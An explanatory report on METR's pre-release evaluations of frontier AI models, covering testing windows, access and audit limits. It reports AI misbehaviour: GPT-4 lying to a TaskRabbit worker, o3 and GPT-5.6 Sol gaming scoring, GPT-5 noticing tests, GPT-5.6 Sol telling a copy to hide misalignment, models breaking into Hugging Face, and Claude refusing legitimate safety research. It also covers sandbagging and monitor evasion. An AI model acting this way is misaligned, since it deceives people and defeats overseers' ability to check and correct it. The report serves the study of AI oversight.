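# METR on its access, testing time and independence when it evaluates AI models before release

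## What is METR, and why did it say it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude?

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. An agent is an AI model that can act on a computer, such as by running code or using a browser, and can work through a task in steps. METR does much of this work with the developers' permission. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both let METR's staff test models before releasing them to the public, which is usually called pre-deployment evaluation.

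Developers cite such tests when they argue that a model is safe to release. The tests' value depends on details outsiders rarely see, such as which version of the model the evaluator had, how long it had access, and whether the company could stop the evaluator from publishing.

METR began as ARC Evals, a small project that Beth Barnes ran inside Paul Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to METR's *Updates* page, the project announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a standalone nonprofit under its present name. ARC Evals tested mainly for "autonomous replication", which its 2023 home page defined as a model's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. If a model plainly cannot manage the basic steps, its developer has a simple argument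 that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR now also studies whether agents take actions that nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

METR set out its procedure in March 2024, a year after the GPT-4 tests, in an example protocol and a companion guide. It designed the protocol for a small team to complete in about a month on a budget of a few million dollars (METR, 2024).

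The developer first gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training, which may differ from the version later released. The evaluator then connects the model to a scaffold, software that sends it a goal and the history so far, carries out the action it chooses, adds the result to the history, and prompts it for the next action. The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training, a process called elicitation. It does this on a set of practice tasks before running the model on a separate test set. It may have to run each task several times, since METR found that success can vary a lot between identical runs.

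For scoring, the 2024 protocol sorted tasks by how long they take a human. Tasks at level *L* take between 4^*L* and 4^(*L*+1) minutes, so level 0 covers quick questions of one to four minutes and level 6 covers projects of 64 to 256 hours, such as writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get a total *L*, and converts the total into hours:

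*H* = 4^*L* / 60

Suppose an agent solves every task at level 0, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the next four levels, and none above that. The total is 3.34 and *H* is about 1.7 hours. METR thought a model scoring under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 0.1%. Its present measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

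Elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, is the hard part of an evaluation. An evaluator may miss a dangerous ability because its elicitation was too weak, so someone has to read the failed runs and find out what went wrong. In the companion guide, METR (2024) separated "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure might be a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. A little training or a software fix would remove any of these, so the evaluator should fix them or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix, and it stands if honest attempts to fix it on the practice tasks have not worked. In the final report, the evaluators should state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance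 dramatically. METR described this guidance as informed guesses, and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using the method.

An evaluator can only make that declaration if the developer has given it enough to work with. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews what each kind of access contributes. Under "black-box" access, the most common kind, the evaluator can send the model text and read what comes back. Safety filters and refusals can hide what the model is able to do if the developer leaves them on. The chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, helps an evaluator tell whether a model is incapable of a task or is refusing or underperforming, but developers often withhold it. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on chosen examples, lets the evaluator remove refusals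 and clumsy use of tools, and test what a thief could do by retraining a stolen model. Evaluators also need time to debug and rerun tests that break.

Most of these gaps make the evaluator more likely to miss a danger, though a rushed evaluator can also overstate one. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators were still getting days rather than weeks to test models.

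### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 as part of its "red teaming", in which outside experts look for a system's flaws by thinking like an attacker. OpenAI reported the outcome in its *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks.

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money, could make more money, copy itself and become more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a specific person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces of its activity, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found the versions it tested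 ineffective at autonomous replication, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of it.

The finding drew far less attention than one episode, in which a TaskRabbit worker asked the model, half joking, whether it was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. METR's *The TaskRabbit example* later explained how much help the model had received. The prompt had told it to hire a human to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A researcher operated the browser for it, and at one point replaced the model's reasoning with a hint to go back to the worker. The attempt still failed, because the CAPTCHA expired. METR gave this help deliberately, to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. The model came up with the lie itself, but the episode is poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do unaided.

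OpenAI acknowledged that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test that final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model's risky capabilities.

METR's paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents on the same 12 tasks. Two were built on the released GPT-4, one on its pre-release version and one on Claude v1.3. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, and those covered only four tasks. All four agents found a password in a file system, but none could count the dogs in a picture or get an open-source model running on a rented server. The researchers judged the agents far from capable of replicating on their own, and thought it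 highly unlikely that casual users could come close without fine-tuning. They added that the results put no upper limit on the risk, since someone else might build better agents.

The same paper shows why the missing final version mattered. The released GPT-4 completed a few more of the tasks than the pre-release version had. OpenAI had trained the released version to be more helpful and harmless, not to be better at replication, and Kinniment and colleagues suggested that the difference might be an example of fine-tuning improving dangerous abilities as a side effect. The evidence is thin, because each agent tried each task only once and the pre-release model also had a shorter context, so it could take in less text at a time. Still, the result is awkward for a pre-deployment evaluation, because the public got the more capable model.

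It is less clear what METR did with Claude before release. The list of evaluation reports on METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has a single entry for "GPT-4 and Claude", dated 17 March 2023, with no version number.

### What an audit would have needed

By 2024 some people understandably took METR for an auditor. In 2023 ARC Evals had described itself as a partner of Anthropic and OpenAI in evaluating their systems, and had raised the possibility of certifying companies that met safety standards. But it had also said further down the same page that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

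METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024) that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, correcting the impression that it had. Its work consisted of informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or of research collaborations, and did not provide meaningful oversight. METR did all of it under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one formally expected the results to inform the decision to release the models. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, a point it made by quoting OpenAI's system card.

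For an audit, the evaluator would have needed the final model and permission to fine-tune it. It would also have had to be free, or obliged, to report its findings, whereas ARC would have needed OpenAI's consent to warn anyone else if it had concluded that GPT-4 *could* replicate. And the company would have had to commit in advance to considering the results before release. METR said it wanted third-party evaluators to have "formal arrangements and access commitments" of this sort, and that it did not yet have them. Whether METR would become an auditor depended on whether governments required access, whether companies offered enough of it, and whether METR could hire the staff without neglecting its first priority, the science of evaluation.

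Others have since tried to put the access requirement into rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not define the word. AEF-1, a standard that METR contributed to according to its *Careers* page, requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing.

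In an online argument about Anthropic's safety policy, a commenter writing from the company's side cited METR's 2024 statement as a sign that no third party could yet carry out a strong audit. Someone replied that METR had blamed the non-disclosure agreement and the poor access, both of which Anthropic could change. That reply seems mostly right, but better terms alone would not have made METR an auditor, because its methods were also at an early stage, as it acknowledged in its March 2024 guide.

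### Were companies using outside evaluators at all?

In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who had just started the blog AI Lab Watch, wrote that many people in AI safety wrongly believed METR had continuing access to unreleased models. He said METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude, which he identified as Claude 2, in the first half of 2023 and had apparently received no special access since. He listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's current use of outside evaluators before release as "nothing". Google DeepMind had shared its Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the British government's AI Safety Institute, but only with their safety training in place and without fine-tuning.

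Stein-Perlman did not accept external red teaming as a substitute for evaluation by an outside team, even if companies did plenty of it. In red teaming, he wrote, several experts each spend perhaps 10 hours trying to provoke bad behaviour, whereas an evaluation team brings tests that took around 10,000 hours to develop. He wanted evaluators to have deeper access than ordinary users, so that if they failed to find a danger, it would be some evidence that users could not find it either.

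His first version left out the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and he added it after Mary Phuong pointed out the omission. Google had given the testers black-box access for several weeks and let them turn the safety filters down or off, which is more access than his account of the field suggests.

Other replies discussed why companies held back. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support. A commenter who wrote as someone involved on the evaluators' side said this was because Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that served its models, and both organisations were growing so fast that the contact people kept changing. The commenter thought that once the set-up exists, a company that trusts the evaluator not to leak can grant access by clicking a button. Stein-Perlman had conceded that sharing a model early raises the risk of leaks. METR says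 in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that it addresses this risk by restricting knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it only by codename.

Another commenter reported a less flattering explanation from someone at one of the companies, who said that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. METR partly supported this in its 2024 guide, where it said it expected the companies to have significantly better agents than the basic ones it supplied. But a company's skill at testing its own models doesn't let outsiders check the results, and Stein-Perlman came to doubt that skill too. In a follow-up, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he argued that the companies were drawing out too little of what their models could do and publishing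 too little for outsiders to tell how much they had missed.

METR's own records fit his account of its access. After March 2023, the next report on its list of evaluations that it produced in partnership with a developer covers OpenAI's GPT-4o and is dated 7 August 2024.

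## How much time and access has METR had, and what could it not conclude?

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists ten more reports, published between the GPT-4o report and late September 2026, on evaluations METR did in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. METR also wrote summaries for Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. The longest testing window on record for these models was about three weeks, and several lasted about a week.

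Most of the details below come from METR or from OpenAI's system cards. The dates for o1-mini, o1-preview and GPT-5 and the one-week figure for Claude 3.7 are less reliable. They come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from METR's reports and other documents and that miclchen only spot-checked. In most of these evaluations, METR worked through an API, an interface that lets outside software query a model on the company's servers.

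| Model | Testing window, or date of report | Version and access | METR's caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 28 August to 9 September 2024 | Access before release | – |
| o1-preview | 3 to 9 September 2024 | Access before release | A few days of extra work on the agent brought large gains |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions | Reports of 30 October 2024 and 31 January 2025 | Partnership with Anthropic | – |
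| o1 | Report of 31 January 2025 | Earlier checkpoint | Hard to put an upper limit on its abilities |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint, some of OpenAI's own results | Quick experiments only |
| Claude 3.7 | Report of 4 April 2025 | Partnership with Anthropic | Most of the work took place in a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Earlier checkpoints, some of OpenAI's own results | Simple scaffolds, higher scores possible |
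| GPT-5 | 10 July to 1 August 2025 | Chain of thought in some tests, answers about training | A capable enough model could have faked the results |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4 to 14 November 2025 | Two checkpoints, some chain of thought, answers about training | OpenAI's answers unverified |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Report of 9 June 2026 | API, a little information from Anthropic | No upper limit found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Report of 26 June 2026, no length given | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw chain of thought | No robust measurement |
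| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning, internal information | Preliminary, rests mainly on what Anthropic supplied |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days | API | Preliminary, no check of alignment or policy thresholds |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Observations of 23 September 2026 | Early snapshot through an API, some internal information | Uncertain about automation of AI research |

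### How the windows compare with 20 business days

The EU's code of practice, which came out in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Four of METR's windows have exact dates, those for o1-mini, o1-preview, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The last three convert as follows, counting the first and last day and leaving out weekends:

- o1-preview had Tuesday 3 to Friday 6 September 2024 and the following Monday, which makes 4 + 1 = 5 working days.
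- GPT-5 had Thursday 10 and Friday 11 July 2025 and then three full weeks, which makes 2 + 15 = 17.
- GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had Tuesday 4 to Friday 7 November 2025 and then one full week, which makes 4 + 5 = 9.

The o1-preview test had a quarter of the recommended 20 days, but it took place ten months before the code existed. The tests of GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 and o3 also predate the code, and METR started on GPT-5 in the month the code came out. The later tests are a fairer comparison, and they had about half of the recommended time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got nine days, Claude Opus 5.5 got ten, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) tested in the late summer of 2026, also got ten.

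The GPT-5 count stops on 1 August, when METR shared its preliminary results. The testing window closes when the results are due, and miclchen found it unclear whether METR still had access in the last week before release. Counting to the model's release on 7 August would give 21 working days and put GPT-5 just over the threshold.

The word "most" in the code leaves room for shorter tests. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, gives its own figure of 20 business days for "substantially novel systems", and METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a small step beyond GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues are stricter and include 20 business days in even the lowest of their three proposed levels of access, which they suggest for minor updates. As of January 2026, they knew of no company that had given an outside evaluator more than that.

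They argue that in three weeks or less, an evaluator can use its existing tools to find obvious problems, but it usually can't design new tests or build a scaffold to suit the model. They also say that long windows delay a release, and that a model can change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator ends up testing something quite different from what the public gets.

METR met this problem to some extent even in its short test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which it gave a dated timeline. OpenAI supplied one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and on 11 November it told METR that the second was final. On 12 November it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Only three of the nine working days from 4 to 14 November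 remained for this, counting the day of the notice.

### What METR could do in a week or two

METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for 7 days, at most five of them working days, according to OpenAI's system card (2025). It ran "quick experiments" with a scaffold that its staff had optimised for o1, which, unlike GPT-4.5, reasons at length before answering. This could easily have lowered GPT-4.5's performance. METR had already seen with o1-preview that a few days of human effort could substantially improve performance on agentic tasks.

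METR estimated GPT-4.5's time horizon at around 30 minutes. Its scores for the model fell between those of GPT-4o and o1, which seemed in line with some internal results that OpenAI had shared and helped METR interpret. This comparison is a useful check on OpenAI's numbers, but it's much weaker evidence about what GPT-4.5 could do with a scaffold made for it. The system card also includes the warning that outsiders who test a fully trained model can give only "limited safety assurances".

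OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the models' system card that METR's work took 15 days. METR wrote in its own report, in a passage that miclchen quotes, that it had done the work "over only three weeks". The two figures may well agree, since three weeks contain 15 working days, but OpenAI did not specify whether it meant working or calendar days. METR also uses "weeks" loosely, since its "two weeks" with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were 11 calendar days between first access and the preliminary report.

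Even on the shorter reading, METR had twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5, but it still considered the time short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's caveat that it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and "only" with "simple agent scaffolds". METR expected that more elicitation could raise the scores. The version METR tested is also a problem. OpenAI wrote that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but described METR's evaluation as covering earlier checkpoints.

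METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both were above the trend it had found earlier. Simple scaffolds tend to limit a model's performance, so the true figures were probably even higher. Such an underestimate is a problem if the aim is to rule out danger.

METR also found that o3 tried to game the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking, in roughly 1% of all attempts. The rate varied by task, and in one task o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR gave successful hacks a score of zero.

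At 1%, such attempts barely change an average. They matter more as a reason to doubt the rest of the data. A model that games a test to score well might also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but it couldn't be sure the outputs would show it. Reliable detection would probably require reading the model's reasoning. METR did not think its results pointed to significant catastrophic risk from o3, but it added that testing capabilities before release was not enough on its own to manage risk.

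### What the chain of thought and the assurance checklist added

For GPT-5, METR got to read some of that reasoning. It reviewed 789 runs with an automated monitor built on o4-mini, and OpenAI reported in the system card that the monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But staff who read the reasoning themselves found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in. It correctly identified the exact task once and guessed wrong in other runs.

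METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this monitoring helped METR decide that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The monitoring also exposed many cases of cheating.

The other addition was an "assurance checklist", a set of questions to OpenAI about things METR could not test from outside. A low score is only reassuring if, for example, nobody has trained the model to hide what it can do. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to conceal misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. It also said it knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically raise performance, and no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results.

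These answers let METR conclude more about GPT-5 than it had about o3. It tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to mislead them significantly about its abilities, or to replicate on its own. It thought this would remain true after some further development. METR said OpenAI's background information gave it much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-deployment evaluations.

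How far that confidence is justified depends on whether the answers are true. When METR used the same checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and had assumed they were true. If OpenAI were mistaken about its training process, METR's test results might look the same. The checklist is still an improvement because it puts the assumptions in writing, so a later investigation could check them.

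Reading the chain of thought also has limits. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, about a tenth of the number for GPT-5. In an earlier trial, the monitor it used had caught 79% of the artificial examples of sandbagging. The monitor flagged seven of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs, and human reviewers dismissed them all as false alarms. METR thought serious sandbagging unlikely but called its evidence weak.

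METR's more basic complaint was that if it had found that GPT-5 posed a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed when it first got access. The dangers it was studying can arise before public release, while a company uses a model internally or if someone steals it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of access

By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR much of what it had lacked in 2023. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version that presumably lacked the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for OpenAI's own coding scaffold, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR still could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon.

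The trouble was cheating. METR detected it at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the cheating runs, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
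- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The figures can vary this much because METR estimates the time horizon from a curve fitted to the model's success on tasks of different lengths. METR has few very long tasks, so a handful of results on them can shift the curve a lot. Discarding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

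None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so giving it a zero could understate its ability. Giving it full marks credits it with work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

Seven months earlier, the treatment of cheating runs had mattered much less. METR found 14 cheating runs among 385 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes raised the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating runs as successes multiplies the estimate by more than 20.

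Better access can help an evaluator catch cheating, but it can't show how well the model would have done had it tried to solve the task properly. METR had to rely on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. From these it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research.

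### The Claude tests of 2026

METR had a different problem with Claude Mythos 5, also in June 2026, because it had too few hard tasks. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on its capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated before could solve, and METR could not find the limit. It wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. More days with the model would not have helped much unless METR had also used them to build such tasks.

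METR's later evaluations relied more on what Anthropic told it. For Mythos 5.1, METR drew mainly on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and background knowledge of earlier models and trends, and used its own tests as a supplement. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and asked only whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with the thresholds in its own policies, or to assess the model's alignment.

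METR (2026) evaluated an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. It believed the snapshot was substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model, on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR based this view mainly on one AI research task and on information from Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

By November, METR's researchers were describing the problem as general. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure, even in models already public.

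## Did OpenAI cut safety testing, and would more time have been enough?

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that the company had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), staff and outside groups had recently been given "just days" to evaluate models. They previously had months, with six months for GPT-4. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

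The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then continued to develop. The second concerned OpenAI's commitment to run specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests require custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models, so it was unclear how o1 or o3-mini would perform.

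Nearly all of the critics were anonymous. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, someone involved in testing o3 said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and called the new pace reckless. Another person said that testers had found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names one critic, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who said that no law requires companies to tell the public what their models can do, and that all of them are in a rush.

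Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story the following week, an unnamed spokesperson said that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced.

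These replies don't refute much of the story. According to Windows Central, OpenAI said automation had allowed it to reduce testing time, so it conceded that the time was shorter and disputed only whether that matters. Automation is a good reason to spend less time running existing tests, but a weaker reason to spend less on the work METR does by hand, such as reading failed runs and adapting a scaffold to a new model. The reply about checkpoints is also too general, since OpenAI had acknowledged that the released GPT-4 was better at some problems than the versions ARC tested.

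### What METR's record can confirm

Within days, TechCrunch's article on METR's short time with o3 seemed to support the story, but a short testing window doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had cut testing time.

METR's record doesn't show its testing time falling from months to days. It already had less than two weeks with each of the o1 models in September 2024, seven months before the article, and a week with GPT-4.5. It had longer with o3 and GPT-5.

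The time METR had to test o3 counts somewhat against the Financial Times's account, because o3 was the model the newspaper's sources were most worried about. Even if METR had only the 15 days that OpenAI counted, it must have started by about 1 April, well before the article appeared. So at least one outside group had more than a few days, though others may have had much less.

The six-month figure for GPT-4 describes a whole testing programme, of which ARC's work was one part. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but miclchen found no statement of how long they had access. Comparing the six months with the time a single evaluator had for a later model may overstate how much testing time fell.

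The two measures can differ a lot even for the same model. Outside red teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, roughly two and a half months before its launch, by miclchen's estimate. Yet Windows Central cites a 2024 report that OpenAI had left its own safety team little time to test GPT-4o, and had sent out launch party invitations before the team ran its tests. A fair comparison would need to show how long the same evaluator had to test GPT-4 and the later models, but neither OpenAI nor METR seems to have published how long ARC had to test GPT-4.

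OpenAI probably did shorten its testing overall, since eight people said so and its own explanation assumes it. METR's record supports the narrower claim that outside evaluators had little time.

There is firmer evidence that OpenAI narrowed the range of risks it tested for. Four days after the article, it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which catastrophic dangers it tests for and how it responds. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring use after release. One anonymous outside researcher found this reasonable because the risk is hard to test for in advance.

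Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly criticised OpenAI's updated framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall that it had been updated. His criticism is the strongest support from a named person for any of the complaints in the Financial Times. The updated framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

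OpenAI still ran some fine-tuning tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and retrain, later in 2025, it fine-tuned them itself to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors, including METR, spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and their feedback changed the final procedure. They did not repeat the experiments, which OpenAI said required infrastructure that few organisations outside the major labs have. The post sets no minimum testing period.

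### Short windows at other companies

Anthropic's outside testers have had no more time than OpenAI's, judging by the testing periods that miclchen collected from the companies' system cards and a few other documents. The evaluators in the table are the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

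| Model and release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access seven days before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
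| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list leaves out the many models for which nobody disclosed a duration, so these windows may not be typical.

Apollo also received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo indicated that its real testing window was shorter than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. METR, by contrast, has usually published a result with caveats when it was short of time. Apollo's decision may be more informative, because readers cannot mistake the lack of an assessment for a reassuring result.

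The complaint had spread by July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), unnamed testers reported getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they quickly reached its usage limits. An evaluator given a week may therefore have much less usable testing time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows and limited access were both "downstream" of companies granting access voluntarily.

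### Why METR thinks release is the wrong deadline

Even giving every tester six months would not have answered METR's main objection. Three months before the Financial Times article, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risks of AI. Such testing makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but a company can endanger the public with a powerful AI model just by possessing it or using it internally.

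METR described three ways this could happen:

- Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use them to do harm.
- Employees could misuse the model in secret.
- The model could itself pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or internal use. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it.

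Testing just before release comes too late for the second and third of these, and testing at any time does little about theft. METR added that training a model is harder to reverse than using it. A company can end the risks of public or staff use by stopping that use, but the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody trains or runs the model again.

METR therefore wanted companies to forecast what their next models could do, and to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. It also called for better security and internal monitoring, much stronger protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure of how companies decide whether to build more powerful models.

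In January 2025 this argument was mostly about what might happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing and without human direction. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal tests. Longer testing would not have prevented this incident, and with the same containment it would have given the models more time to break out.

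In 2026, METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. To METR, this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked and would probably catch worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning goals that differ from what its developers intend.

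An evaluator that only sends queries to a model may not be able to tell good behaviour from well-hidden bad behaviour, however many weeks it has. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot check whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) described outside assessment as mostly testing models' capabilities, usually with little more access than the public has. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) reported that most outside evaluations had still not included access to developers' live internal systems, though METR has begun some work inside companies.

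### The case for a minimum window

In the footnotes to its January 2025 argument, METR called testing before release "likely a necessary measure" and said that it can prevent many harms, such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime or to learn about weapons of mass destruction. METR emphasized other policies because companies had neglected them more.

Time still matters for those harms. If the anonymous account of GPT-4 is right, testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months, and a one-week test might well have missed them. Automated tests might find the same capabilities faster today, but they would not have provided the new experiments that Apollo wanted for Claude Opus 4.6.

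Even short outside tests find things that a company has missed. The UK AI Security Institute told Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused some of its requests for help with research. Anthropic's own employees had reported, at most, an occasional need to reword a prompt. Anthropic then reproduced the refusals and worked to reduce them in Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 14% of a set of reasonable safety research tasks, down from around 60%. The refusals were a usefulness problem rather than a hidden danger, but such refusals can also use up part of an evaluator's few days of testing.

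Competition is another reason to set a fixed minimum testing time. A company that waits four weeks for its testers while its competitors wait one will fall behind, but a rule that binds all of them removes most of that disadvantage. The EU's figure of 20 business days is the closest to such a rule, although its wording allows exceptions.

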